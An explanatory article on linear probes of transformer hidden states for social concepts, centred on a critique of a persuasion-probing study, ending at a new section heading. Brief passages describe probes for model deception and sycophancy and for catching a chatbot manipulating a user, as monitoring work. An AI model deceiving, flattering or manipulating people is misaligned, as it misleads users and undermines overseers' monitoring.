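# Linear probing of transformer representations for social and interactional concepts

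## Hidden states, linear classifiers and social concepts

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. Researchers have trained such probes for about a decade, first on grammar and word meaning, and later on sentiment and truthfulness. More recently, they have looked for social properties, such as whether one speaker is persuading another, what a listener feels or believes, and whether a reply gives in to social pressure.

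Suppose a probe of this kind identifies persuasive conversations with 90% accuracy. The model's hidden states may represent something about the exchange. But persuasive people also favour certain words, and a probe that responds only to those words would score well too. Even if the hidden states do represent who is persuading whom, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that this affects what the model writes next. To tell these cases apart, we need to know something about what a probe reads.

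### From a conversation to vectors

The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before a transformer processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The transformer receives a conversation, like any other text, as one sequence of tokens, with a few special tokens marking where each party's turn begins.

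The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises each token's vector based on the tokens before it. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier.

A *hidden state* is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, so a conversation of 500 tokens produces 16,000 hidden states, and studies probe only some of them. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026), a study of long conversations with that model and two others, uses hidden states from six layers per model, and only at the last token before the reply begins. This is a natural choice because the model has processed the whole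 exchange by then.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. A layer has two parts, an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Writing a for the output of the attention part and m for the output of the MLP, the hidden state after layer 5 is

h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + m₅

and, if one unrolls this back to the start,

h₅ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₅ + m₅)

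where h₀ is the vector the model first looked up. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. What one layer writes there stays until another layer actively cancels it. So a probe at layer 20 has access to the accumulated work of twenty layers, including anything that no later layer will ever pick up.

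The attention part consists of several *attention heads* that run in parallel. In Elhage and colleagues' account, the heads' basic function is to move information by reading from one token's residual stream and writing to another's. In chat models, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. MLPs process each token separately, so if a hidden state in someone's fourth message carries information about what the other person wrote in the first, attention heads moved it there.

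### Training a classifier on a frozen model

To freeze a model is to fix all its weights, so that nothing the researcher does afterwards can change it. The researcher then runs labelled texts through the frozen model, saves a hidden state h for each text, and fits a classifier to predict the labels. For a yes-or-no label the classifier is usually

p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, sums the products, adds a constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a probability. If it predicts well on texts it was not trained on, the property is *decodable* from that layer. The weight vector w has as many entries as the hidden state, so it also defines a direction in the same space, called a *concept direction*. Hidden states further along this direction get a higher probability. A cruder way to find a concept direction is to subtract the average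 hidden state of the negative examples from that of the positive examples.

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network to measure it without disturbing it. Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers, not language models. In the vision network ResNet-50, their probes' error rate fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block before the output.

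Alain and Bengio used linear classifiers rather than far more powerful ones for two practical reasons. The last layer of an image classifier is itself linear, so a linear probe measures how close each earlier layer's representation is to a form the network can use. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. They also argued more generally that a network discards information from layer to layer but puts what remains into a form that is easier to use. They gave the example of a picture of a lion. The raw bytes of the image file contain more information than the picture on the screen, but only the picture would help a person standing in the savannah.

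Later researchers also worried that a strong classifier may learn the task itself, rather than show what the representation already encodes. Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, describes a test by Hewitt and Liang in which the labels are random, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. Linear probes tended to be much more accurate on real labels than on random ones. The gap tended to be smaller for non-linear probes, which suggests that some of their accuracy on real labels also came from memorisation.

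*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that one should always use the best probe available, even if it is complex, because the purpose of probing is to measure how much information a representation holds about a property. It also proves that, under a mild assumption, a model's representations hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. This result is a good argument for weak probes. If the total is always the same as in the text, measuring it can't show what the model has done with the text, but measuring how easily a simple classifier can extract the property can.

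### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes make sense if models tend to represent each concept as a direction in activation space, so that the further a hidden state lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. This is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which remains unconfirmed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025, and criticizes most of them for assuming the hypothesis without testing it.

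The linear representation hypothesis is hard to defend as a claim about all concepts. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weaker claim, that models represent some concepts linearly, has plenty of support, with sentiment, gender and refusal among the examples. But it is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as a concept the claim doesn't cover. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

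The word "linear" is also ambiguous. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the idea that a hidden state is a sum of concept directions from the idea that a linear readout can recover each concept from that sum. A linear probe tests the second idea, which the first does not guarantee because overlapping directions interfere with one another. Even when both hold, the number of concepts that fit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which leaves room for concepts as specific as "the user has stopped arguing".

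The best-known lesson in how to use the hypothesis that models represent concepts linearly comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a small transformer learned to produce legal moves from move sequences alone, and non-linear probes recovered the board position from its hidden states better than linear ones did. This looked like evidence against linear representation. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then reported that linear probes worked well with different labels. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, linear probes score only 62–75% when they classify a square's disc as black or white, but 99% when they classify it as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. A linear probe can therefore fail because of its labels even when the information is linearly represented, so its failure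 is weak evidence against linear representation. That the "mine or yours" labels worked is also suggestive for research on social concepts.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation can be tested only if it specifies a model, a place in the model, a precisely defined feature and a dataset. "Language models represent persuasion linearly" is therefore too vague to test. A testable version would be that a linear classifier at layer 15 of a particular model separates persuaded from unpersuaded listeners in a particular set of conversations, with at most 10% error.

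### From grammar to dialogue

Researchers began probing language representations slightly before the method had a name. Belinkov traces the practice to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Over the next few years, researchers probed translation systems and sentence encoders for tense, part of speech, sentence length and many other properties. Almost all of these are properties of a word or a sentence.

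In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) froze several chat models and trained classifiers on their internal states for eight tasks, including detecting a speaker's intent and judging whether two speakers contradict each other. The classifiers were small two-layer networks, so these were not linear probes. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on averages of off-the-shelf word vectors, which contain no information about word order or who answered whom. On the contradiction task, the classifiers using these averages scored 70.3%, while those using the internal states of the larger chat models scored between 58.5% and 66.8%. Shuffling the turns of the training conversations barely changed the results.

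Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2020), in *How To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, used logistic regression, a linear classifier, to probe the hidden states of dialogue models. Their transformer's replies matched the reference text much more closely than those of older recurrent networks, but classifiers using its hidden states did worse on most probing tasks. On identifying a conversation's current topic, the transformer scored 57 out of 100, an untrained copy with random weights scored 80, and the best recurrent models scored about 90. Every trained model scored close to zero on inferring a speaker's personal characteristics.

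The largest of these models had about 70 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama-3.1-8B, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models encode. The comparison with baselines remains useful, because a probe score for a conversational property is meaningful only relative to the score from the words alone or from a random network.

### What makes a concept interactional

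An *interactional concept* is a property of an exchange or of a relation between parties, such as persuasion, deference or one speaker's view of another.

Whether a message contains the word "please" depends only on its words, and the vector the model first looks up for that token is enough to settle it. Positive sentiment is a property of a single text, so a reader can tell whether a film review is favourable without knowing who else has spoken. Truth depends on a statement and the world. "Paris is in France" is true no matter who says it or to whom. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work by Marks and Tegmark in which a simple linear probe separated true from false statements across many topics.

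Suppose Ana and Ben are in a car. Ana says they should take the coast road, and Ben answers, "You know these roads better than I do." If Ben has spent the last ten minutes arguing for the motorway, and Ana has just mentioned that it closes at six, he is conceding. If nobody has disagreed about anything and Ben is simply a guest, he is being polite. If Ana's last two shortcuts led them the wrong way, he is being sarcastic. His sentence alone isn't enough to tell which he means.

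The three versions also start out the same inside a transformer, which looks up identical vectors for Ben's words. A probe on those vectors therefore can't distinguish the versions. Any difference in later layers must come from the earlier turns, through attention heads. But that difference may be shallow. The hidden states might encode something like "Ben has given way", or only a trace of the word "farmyard".

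### Three claims

A probe result can support, or seem to support, three claims about a concept such as concession:

1. The concept is decodable from the model's hidden states.
2. The model uses the decoded information when it produces its output.
3. The information it uses is the concept itself, and not something that merely tends to accompany it.

A probe tests only whether the concept is decodable. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and think the literature often conflates the two. Information can be decodable without being used. Belinkov reports an experiment in which every training example had the same value of a certain linguistic property, so the model had no reason to learn it, yet a probe could still predict the property from the model's hidden states. Barez and colleagues describe "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation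 never uses. Some philosophical accounts include use in the definition of representation. Under a criterion of Harding's, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, a pattern of activity represents something only if the system uses that information to perform its task.

Researchers have to interfere with the model to test whether it uses the information a probe finds. *Steering* means adding a concept direction to the hidden states while the model runs, to see whether its output changes. *Ablation* means removing a direction or a component from the computation, to see what the model can no longer do.

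Neither intervention establishes what the direction represents, which is easy to get wrong, as an experiment at Google DeepMind shows. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear classifier fitted to the hidden states of Gemma 3, an open model, to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. The classifier worked well on new questions. But when the questions followed a short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave a few inverted answers, the classifier scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The researchers suspected that the classifier's direction had tracked which answer was appropriate to give, which is ordinarily the true one.

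They refitted the classifier with opposite-day examples in the training data, which should have removed the confusion. The new direction still worked for basic science questions. But when they replayed a long conversation about machine consciousness that a different model had produced, the scores for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" flipped during the conversation. Steering along a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. These findings complicate probing for concession or persuasion, because the examples are all conversations, and a direction fitted on second turns may represent something else by the twentieth.

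## Building a probe for conversations, with persuasion as the example

Most of the work in building a probe comes before training. The researcher has to decide what counts as persuasion, find conversations with and without it, and choose which of the model's hidden states to use. Each choice affects what the probe detects.

### Deciding what counts as persuaded

Persuading someone could mean changing their mind, getting them to say it has changed, or getting them to act. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) measured action. They paid pairs of online workers to chat about the charity Save the Children, and randomly assigned one person in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of the task payment. After the chat, both people typed a donation into a private text box. Of the 1,017 people being persuaded (the "persuadees"), 545 gave something and 472 gave nothing.

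The donation is a better label than most because real money was involved, but it doesn't measure whether people changed their minds, since some donors might have given anyway. One persuadee praised the charity, promised to donate later through its website together with a daughter, and gave $0 on the day. That conversation is labeled a failure, so a probe that classifies it as a success is marked wrong.

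Researchers can get labels more easily by asking a language model to judge how each conversation ended, or by having two models act out a conversation whose ending is fixed in advance. These labels mean different things, so when a probe is trained on scripted endings and tested on donations, both the text and the definition of the label change.

### Finding conversations that differ in one way

A probe can use any difference between the two classes. If the persuaded people in the training data are discussing charities and the unpersuaded people are discussing gym memberships, a probe that only detects talk of charities will score very well. Researchers therefore try to collect pairs of texts that match in everything but the label.

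In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B by giving the model the same true statement twice, each time cut off five words before its end. Only the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) differed, describing the assistant as honest in one case and deceptive in the other. They excluded the system prompt's tokens from the probe's input, because otherwise the probe could have just detected the word "deceptive".

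A probe for sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with a user's false claim, could succeed by detecting agreement of any kind if it were trained only on matched pairs. To prevent this, 29% of the non-sycophantic examples in the sycophancy dataset were replies that agreed with a user who was right. A persuasion dataset needs similar cases, such as people who refuse warmly or grumble before saying yes.

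Language models can write such data in bulk, but their wording tends to make the label too obvious. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences. When they asked GPT-4o for these directly, it relied too much on particular words. So they had it invent situations and then write messages for each one in varying tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a classifier that only counts words, and used it to remove examples in which words like "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label.

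### Choosing a layer and a token

The classifier needs one vector per conversation, but the model produces one for every token at every layer. Researchers usually choose the layer by cross-validation. They set aside one part of the training data at a time, train on the rest, and keep the layer whose classifier scores best on the parts set aside. Choosing the layer by its score on the test data would inflate the test result.

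The simplest token to probe is the last one. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the full stop at the end of each true or false statement. When they used the last word instead, the hidden states for statements ending in the same word, such as "China", sometimes clustered together whether or not the statements were true. In a conversation, the natural equivalent of the full stop is the end of a turn. Applying the probe at the end of each turn gives a curve of its output over the conversation.

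Another option is to average the hidden states of all n tokens:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Averaging the hidden states across tokens is called *mean pooling*. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that averaging can recover information that no single position keeps, because each hidden state contains information about earlier tokens only in compressed form. Applying a linear probe to the averaged hidden state gives the same score as applying it to each token and averaging the scores.

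*Attention pooling* learns which tokens to weight most heavily. In its simplest form, the probe has two learned vectors, q and v, and computes

aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · hᵢ)

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · hⱼ)

where aⱼ is the weight on token j. The weights depend on the hidden states, so this is no longer a strictly linear probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) moves further from linearity by passing the hidden states through a small MLP first.

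None of these methods is best for every concept. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes were consistently bad at detecting high stakes, while attention and mean pooling did well. On real conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's best mean-pooled probe for high stakes also did better than their best last-token probe, with an AUROC of 0.774 compared with 0.687. For sycophancy, however, the last-token probe did best, at 0.879, and mean pooling did worst.

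They attribute this to the evidence being in different places. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on the whole situation, but their sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also found that no method was best overall. The last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and taking the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance content. It's hard to know in advance which method will suit persuasion, because a person may give in with a single sentence or soften over ten turns.

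The special tokens that mark turns are the same in every conversation, so including them when averaging activations dilutes the information from the other tokens. In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes training data, these special tokens made up 53% of each example.

### Fitting the probe

Once each conversation has a vector h and a label y (1 for persuaded, 0 for not), fitting takes little computation. Logistic regression computes p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and looks for the weights that minimise

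L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The first part is large when the probe gives a confident wrong answer. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty matters because a hidden state in Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 numbers. With only 200 training examples, some set of weights will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so perfect accuracy on the training data is not evidence that the probe has learned to detect persuasion.

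The alternative is the difference of averages:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average hidden state of the persuaded examples and μ⁻ that of the unpersuaded ones. This requires no training at all.

In this invented example, a hidden state has only two numbers. In two conversations, someone asks a friend to donate to a charity, and in two others, someone asks a friend to join a gym. On each topic, one friend agrees and one refuses.

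| Conversation | Hidden state | Score | Probability of "persuaded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, agrees | (5, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Charity, refuses | (5, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Gym, agrees | (1, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Gym, refuses | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |

The agreeing conversations average (3, 3) and the refusing ones (3, 1), so θ = (0, 2) and the topic cancels out. We set b = −(0 × 3 + 2 × 2) = −4 to put the boundary halfway between the averages, at (3, 2). A new conversation with hidden state (4, 2.5) gets a score of 0 × 4 + 2 × 2.5 − 4 = 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so the probe gives it a 73% chance of being a success.

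Suppose we had collected only the charity agreement and the gym refusal. The difference between them would be θ = (4, 2), which is mostly a direction for the topic, and b would be −16. The charity refusal at (5, 1) would score 20 + 2 − 16 = 6, so the probe would assign a 99.8% probability that this person had agreed.

With all four conversations, logistic regression finds the same direction as the difference of averages. The two methods differ when the topic also affects the second number. If we add 1 to that number in both charity conversations and subtract 1 in both gym conversations, the agreements move to (5, 4) and (1, 2) and the refusals to (5, 2) and (1, 0). The averages stay the same, so θ is still (0, 2), but the gym agreement and the charity refusal now both score 0. With little or no penalty on the weights, logistic regression moves towards the direction (−1, 2), which separates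 the classes perfectly.

Marks and Tegmark use an example like this to argue against logistic regression for finding concept directions. If the model represents agreement by the second number alone, the difference of averages gives the right direction, while logistic regression gives a mixture of "agrees" and "isn't talking about charity". The mixture sorts these four conversations better but describes the model's representation of agreement less accurately. For classifying data like the training data, they also propose replacing θ · h with θ · Σ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states within each class. This tilts the boundary while keeping θ as the estimate of the concept direction.

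Training can also add noise. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that accuracy differed by up to about 8% between training runs of the same classifier. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution, so its accuracy shouldn't vary between runs if training converges. Attention probes have no such guarantee, and Bajwa and Poesio trained each of theirs three times and averaged the scores.

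### Scoring it

Accuracy depends on the threshold, and a threshold that works on one dataset may work poorly on another. With a difference of averages, the probabilities are also somewhat arbitrary, because doubling θ and b in the example would change the probability from 0.73 to 0.88 without changing the direction.

The usual measure is therefore AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The modified example has four possible pairs of one agreement and one refusal. The difference of averages ranks three pairs correctly and ties on one, which counts as half, so its AUROC is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. Logistic regression ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1.0.

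A probe can have a high AUROC and still not be ready to use. McKenzie and colleagues picked a probe type whose AUROC averaged more than 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations when the threshold was set to falsely flag 1% of low-stakes ones.

The choice of test data often matters more than the choice of measure. Turns from the same conversation resemble each other, so they should all go into either the training set or the test set. A harder test is transfer to conversations from another source. Several of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes scored a perfect 1.0 on held-out examples from their own dataset. The best probe still scored 0.992 on a different dataset that kept the training data's format, but the best score was only 0.706 on role-play dialogues where the honest and deceptive answers had different wording. Adding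 a small amount of data from the new source can help. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 examples from the target data were enough to improve their probes.

### Why not just measure similarity?

A common shortcut is to skip the training and compare hidden states by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A straight line can separate persuaded conversations from the rest even when the persuaded ones don't have similar hidden states. In the first version of the example, the line separates the classes perfectly, but each of the four conversations is most similar to one with the opposite outcome, so labelling a conversation by its nearest neighbour fails every time. The charity agreement at (5, 3), for instance, has a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the other agreement, 0.94 to the charity refusal and 0.97 to the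 gym refusal. Cosine similarity depends on the whole vector, so a large difference unrelated to the label can outweigh a small one that is related to it.

*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* found this in real models. The researchers wrote 30 personas, such as a formal expert or an anxious beginner, and put each one in a system prompt. Three chat models then held 600 conversations each, with 15 assistant turns per conversation. The task was to identify the model's persona from a hidden state. The scores are AUROCs averaged over the 30 personas.

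| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Nearest neighbours by cosine | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine within 10 directions taken from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine within the 10 directions of greatest variation | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The score was 0.5 with shuffled labels. Someone relying on cosine similarity would have concluded that the hidden states of Qwen and Mistral contain almost nothing about the persona.

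The lower two rows of the table help explain the gap. Keeping only ten directions from a trained probe recovers much of the loss, so cosine similarity has some use once the irrelevant directions are removed. Keeping the ten directions along which the hidden states vary most makes the results slightly worse. The hidden states do encode the persona, but most of the variation between conversations comes from something else.

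On single sentences labelled for sentiment, the gap between probe and cosine was much smaller, and restricting the comparison to the probe's directions barely helped or made the results worse. Conversations may be especially prone to the problem, but the two datasets also differed in size and other ways, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated the cause. The high probe scores also call for caution, because the model had processed the persona's system prompt and the same 30 personas appeared in training and test conversations. A probe could therefore do well by recognising traces of the prompt.

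### The persuasion study

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, applied the whole procedure to persuasion, and describe their work as the first to do so. They trained three kinds of linear probe on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model:

- an outcome probe, for whether the persuadee gives in;
- a strategy probe, for whether the persuader appeals to logic, emotion or credibility;
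- five personality probes, one for each of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

The strategy probe has a weight vector for each of its three classes and turns the three resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Models in the GPT-4o family generated the training data, with about 100 examples per class. For the outcome probe, one model played the persuader and another the persuadee, in roles such as a teacher and a school principal. The persuadee's instructions fixed the ending. In one case, a member of a homeowners' association board had to "clearly accept the proposal on the 3rd interaction". The labels are still imperfect. One conversation marked as a success ends with the principal feeling "more optimistic" about a new teaching method and proposing to discuss next steps, but not clearly agreeing to it.

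Jaipersaud and colleagues tested the probes on two datasets. DailyPersuasion consists of dialogues written by GPT models, typically about ten turns long, in which the persuader gets straight to the point. PersuasionforGood is Wang and colleagues' collection of charity chats, which average about 20 turns and include small talk and goodbyes. After every turn, the researchers applied the probes to the conversation so far. They chose a late layer because it did best on DailyPersuasion. Because DailyPersuasion was also a test set, the results on it may be slightly inflated.

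#### When the outcome becomes readable

On DailyPersuasion, the outcome probe did poorly for most of the conversation and then improved sharply, reaching a perfect AUROC at the second-to-last turn. On the human chats, it did best at turns 8, 10 and 12, and worse before and after.

This is consistent with where in the conversation people decide. Jaipersaud and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to find the turn at which the persuadee gave in, for 56 dialogues from DailyPersuasion and 100 from PersuasionforGood. It was usually the last turn in the GPT-written DailyPersuasion dialogues, while decisions in the human dialogues of PersuasionforGood were spread over the middle. The first author checked about 25 of GPT-4.1's answers per dataset and disagreed with none for DailyPersuasion and 4 of 26 for PersuasionforGood.

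The decline after the middle is odd. Someone who agreed to donate at turn 10 has still agreed at turn 18, and the model still has access to turn 10. If the probe were tracking whether the persuadee had agreed, it should do at least as well at the end as in the middle.

One of the refusals suggests why the probe goes wrong. The persuadee says "I just can't see doing that" and later explains a preference for choosing charities independently, and the probe's score correctly drops. Then the two wish each other a good day, and the score climbs again. Jaipersaud and colleagues acknowledge that the probe confuses friendly closing remarks with persuasion. People who turn down a charity are often polite about it, so this isn't a rare case. A rise in the score may only mean that the last few turns were pleasant, so one can't take the curve for a single conversation as a record of the persuadee's changing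 mind.

The probe may be only partly responsible for the drop in accuracy late in a conversation. When the researchers asked Llama directly whether the persuadee had been won over, its answers were also most accurate in the middle of the conversation and less accurate towards the end. A model with only 3 billion parameters may fail to track the conversation that far.

#### Who wrote the refusals

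Jaipersaud and colleagues thought successful persuasion was overrepresented in both test sets, so they had GPT-4.1 write more conversations in which the persuader fails. The resulting human test set had 232 persuaded and 169 unpersuaded dialogues. It seems to draw on the part of PersuasionforGood that Wang and colleagues annotated in detail, which has only 300 dialogues. If so, GPT-4.1 wrote at least 101 of the 169 unpersuaded dialogues, or about 60%, while people wrote all the persuaded ones.

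That is a serious problem for a test of transfer to human conversation, because a probe could raise its score by detecting which dialogues a machine wrote. The probe did badly on the first few turns, where authorship should already be detectable, which suggests that this isn't the main explanation for its score. But GPT-4.1 was instructed to depict failure, and it may well write clearer refusals than a tired online worker does. The AUROC on PersuasionforGood is probably too high an estimate for human conversations, though it's hard to say by how much. The additional dialogues may not have been necessary, since the full collection has 472 persuadees who gave nothing.

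#### Comparison with prompting

The researchers compared the probes with prompting Llama-3.2-3B itself and GPT-4.1-Nano, a small commercial model. For outcomes, the probe and the prompted Llama had nearly identical peaks at roughly the same turns, so Llama could report the information the probe found when asked for it.

The probe's advantage over prompting is speed. It needs only one multiplication per hidden state, while prompting requires a new run of the model for every question at every turn. But the timing comparison assumes that the hidden states already exist, which is reasonable for a company monitoring its own chatbot, since the chatbot computes them anyway. Someone analysing old transcripts has to run the model over them first.

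#### How much context the probe needs

Jaipersaud and colleagues also tested the outcome probe on single replies from DailyPersuasion, without the rest of the conversation, and it classified 91% of them correctly. When given individual replies from the human chats, it tended to score those that human annotators had marked as agreeing to donate high and those marked as refusing low.

This is good evidence that the probe responds to what people say rather than to a quirk of the format. It also makes the concept less interactional than it sounds. If "Alright, I'll give it a try" is enough to get the right answer, the probe needs no information about what the other person proposed or whether the speaker resisted at first. The study has no text baseline to show how well the words alone would predict persuasion.

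The same experiment shows that accuracy can be misleading. Another probe, trained only on single turns, labeled most of the replies as persuaded, and just 68% of its labels were correct. It scored 97% on whole conversations from DailyPersuasion because persuasion succeeded in most of them.

The researchers then deleted words one at a time to see how the score changed. In two refusals, deleting "No" or "Not" changed the score strongly and could switch the probe's classification to "persuaded". In an acceptance, deleting "Ok" or another positive word had a weaker effect, and no single deletion switched the classification. This suggests that the probe responds to the meaning of a reply, since a refusal without its "not" does read as an acceptance. But a crude detector of negative words would react in much the same way, and three examples can't rule that out. The test also changes the text the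 model reads, so it measures the probe's sensitivity but doesn't show whether Llama uses the direction the probe found.

#### Strategies

Jaipersaud and colleagues had trouble finding strategy labels to test against. GPT-4's labels agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (Cohen's kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers concluded that strategy labels are inherently subjective and used GPT-4.1-Nano's judgements as the reference instead of human ones.

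I would draw a different conclusion from the low kappa.

Wang and colleagues had four coders apply a finer scheme that included ten strategies, and the coders' agreement on a similar measure (Krippendorff's alpha) was above 0.70 for every category. Since people who had trained together could apply the labels fairly consistently, the disagreement may be due more to GPT-4 than to the concept. If so, replacing the human labels with those of a smaller GPT model weakened the test.

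The comparison is also lenient. For each turn, the researchers averaged the probe's strategy probabilities over all dialogues, did the same for GPT-4.1-Nano and the prompted Llama, and measured the distance between the averages. On most turns, the probe was closer to GPT-4.1-Nano than the prompted Llama was. But two averages can match even if the probe is wrong about most individual dialogues. Credibility appeals are also by far the most common of the three strategies in these chats. Wang and colleagues' coders counted 779 sentences with credibility appeals, 325 with logical ones and 237 with emotional ones, so a probe that favoured credibility regardless of the text would get fairly close to GPT-4.1-Nano's averages. The result shows that the probe and GPT-4.1-Nano give similar averages over the dataset, but it doesn't show that the probe can identify the strategy in a given message.

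#### Personality

Personality had better labels because participants in PersuasionforGood filled in a Big Five questionnaire before chatting. The researchers converted each probe's probability to the questionnaire's 1-to-5 scale and measured the squared error on 100 dialogues.

No method was best overall. The probe was best at predicting extraversion but did worse than the other two methods on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Prompting Llama worked best for conscientiousness. All three methods had lower errors for agreeableness than for extraversion, and Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that agreeableness may be easier to see in the text. Agreeableness may also vary less between people, in which case guessing the average for everyone would give a low error too.

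Some chats contain little evidence of a speaker's personality. It would be hard for anyone to tell how extraverted a person is from ten short replies about a charity.

The personality probes were more useful for predicting refusals. Flagging every persuadee with a very low agreeableness score or a very high neuroticism score at turns 3 to 5 caught a large share of the eventual refusals with few false alarms. High agreeableness and low neuroticism didn't predict success nearly as well. Low agreeableness scores might predict refusal because the "agreeableness" probe measures how cooperative someone sounds in this conversation, and people who are about to refuse sound less cooperative. In one successful conversation, the score dropped sharply when the persuadee merely asked for more information. The result might instead mean that disagreeable people are harder to persuade, but the first explanation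 is simpler.

The study's most ambitious finding, that persuadees with higher extraversion scores tended to be in conversations with more emotional appeals, has the same difficulty. The pattern appeared in both datasets, but the extraversion scores and the measure of emotional appeals both come from probes on the same model's hidden states. An emotional tone in the conversation could therefore raise both, whatever the persuadee is like. Jaipersaud and colleagues advise caution about these correlations because extraversion is hard to predict from text.

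### A reader, not a participant

Llama-3.2-3B processed finished transcripts of conversations it hadn't written. In PersuasionforGood, people persuaded other people, and in DailyPersuasion, GPT models played both parts. The study's probes therefore show what a model's hidden states contain when it processes persuasion between other parties, even though the study's title is about how language models persuade.

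*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* makes the same distinction for deception, and notes that earlier work on detecting falsehoods generally used responses written by humans instead of the model's own. Whether the distinction matters depends on the probe's purpose. For sorting transcripts, a model that only reads the text is enough. For catching a chatbot while it is manipulating someone, it would help to know whether the same direction works when the model is choosing the words, which the persuasion study doesn't test. The study says probes are expected to be most useful in that setting, and that it used existing transcripts for convenience.

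*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) measures a model that takes part in the conversation as the persuadee. After each of the model's turns, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the model three yes-or-no questions in the copy, including whether the persuader's approach is working on it. The score for each question is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". They discard the copy afterward, so the questions never affect the conversation. The scores come from the party whose attitude is in question, but they are based on its answers rather than its hidden states, so this isn't a linear probe. One could train a probe on the model's hidden states to predict the scores turn by turn, which would avoid labeling a whole conversation by its ending.

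Jaipersaud and colleagues also did not intervene on the hidden states. Their results support the claim that persuasion outcomes can be decoded from Llama-3.2-3B, with the reservations about tone and test data, but they don't show whether Llama's behavior depends on the direction they found. Because they had already prompted Llama to say whether the persuadee was persuaded, they could have run a first test by adding the outcome probe's direction to the hidden states while Llama processed a refusal and checking whether its answer changed.

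## Separating the speaker's emotions from the other party's

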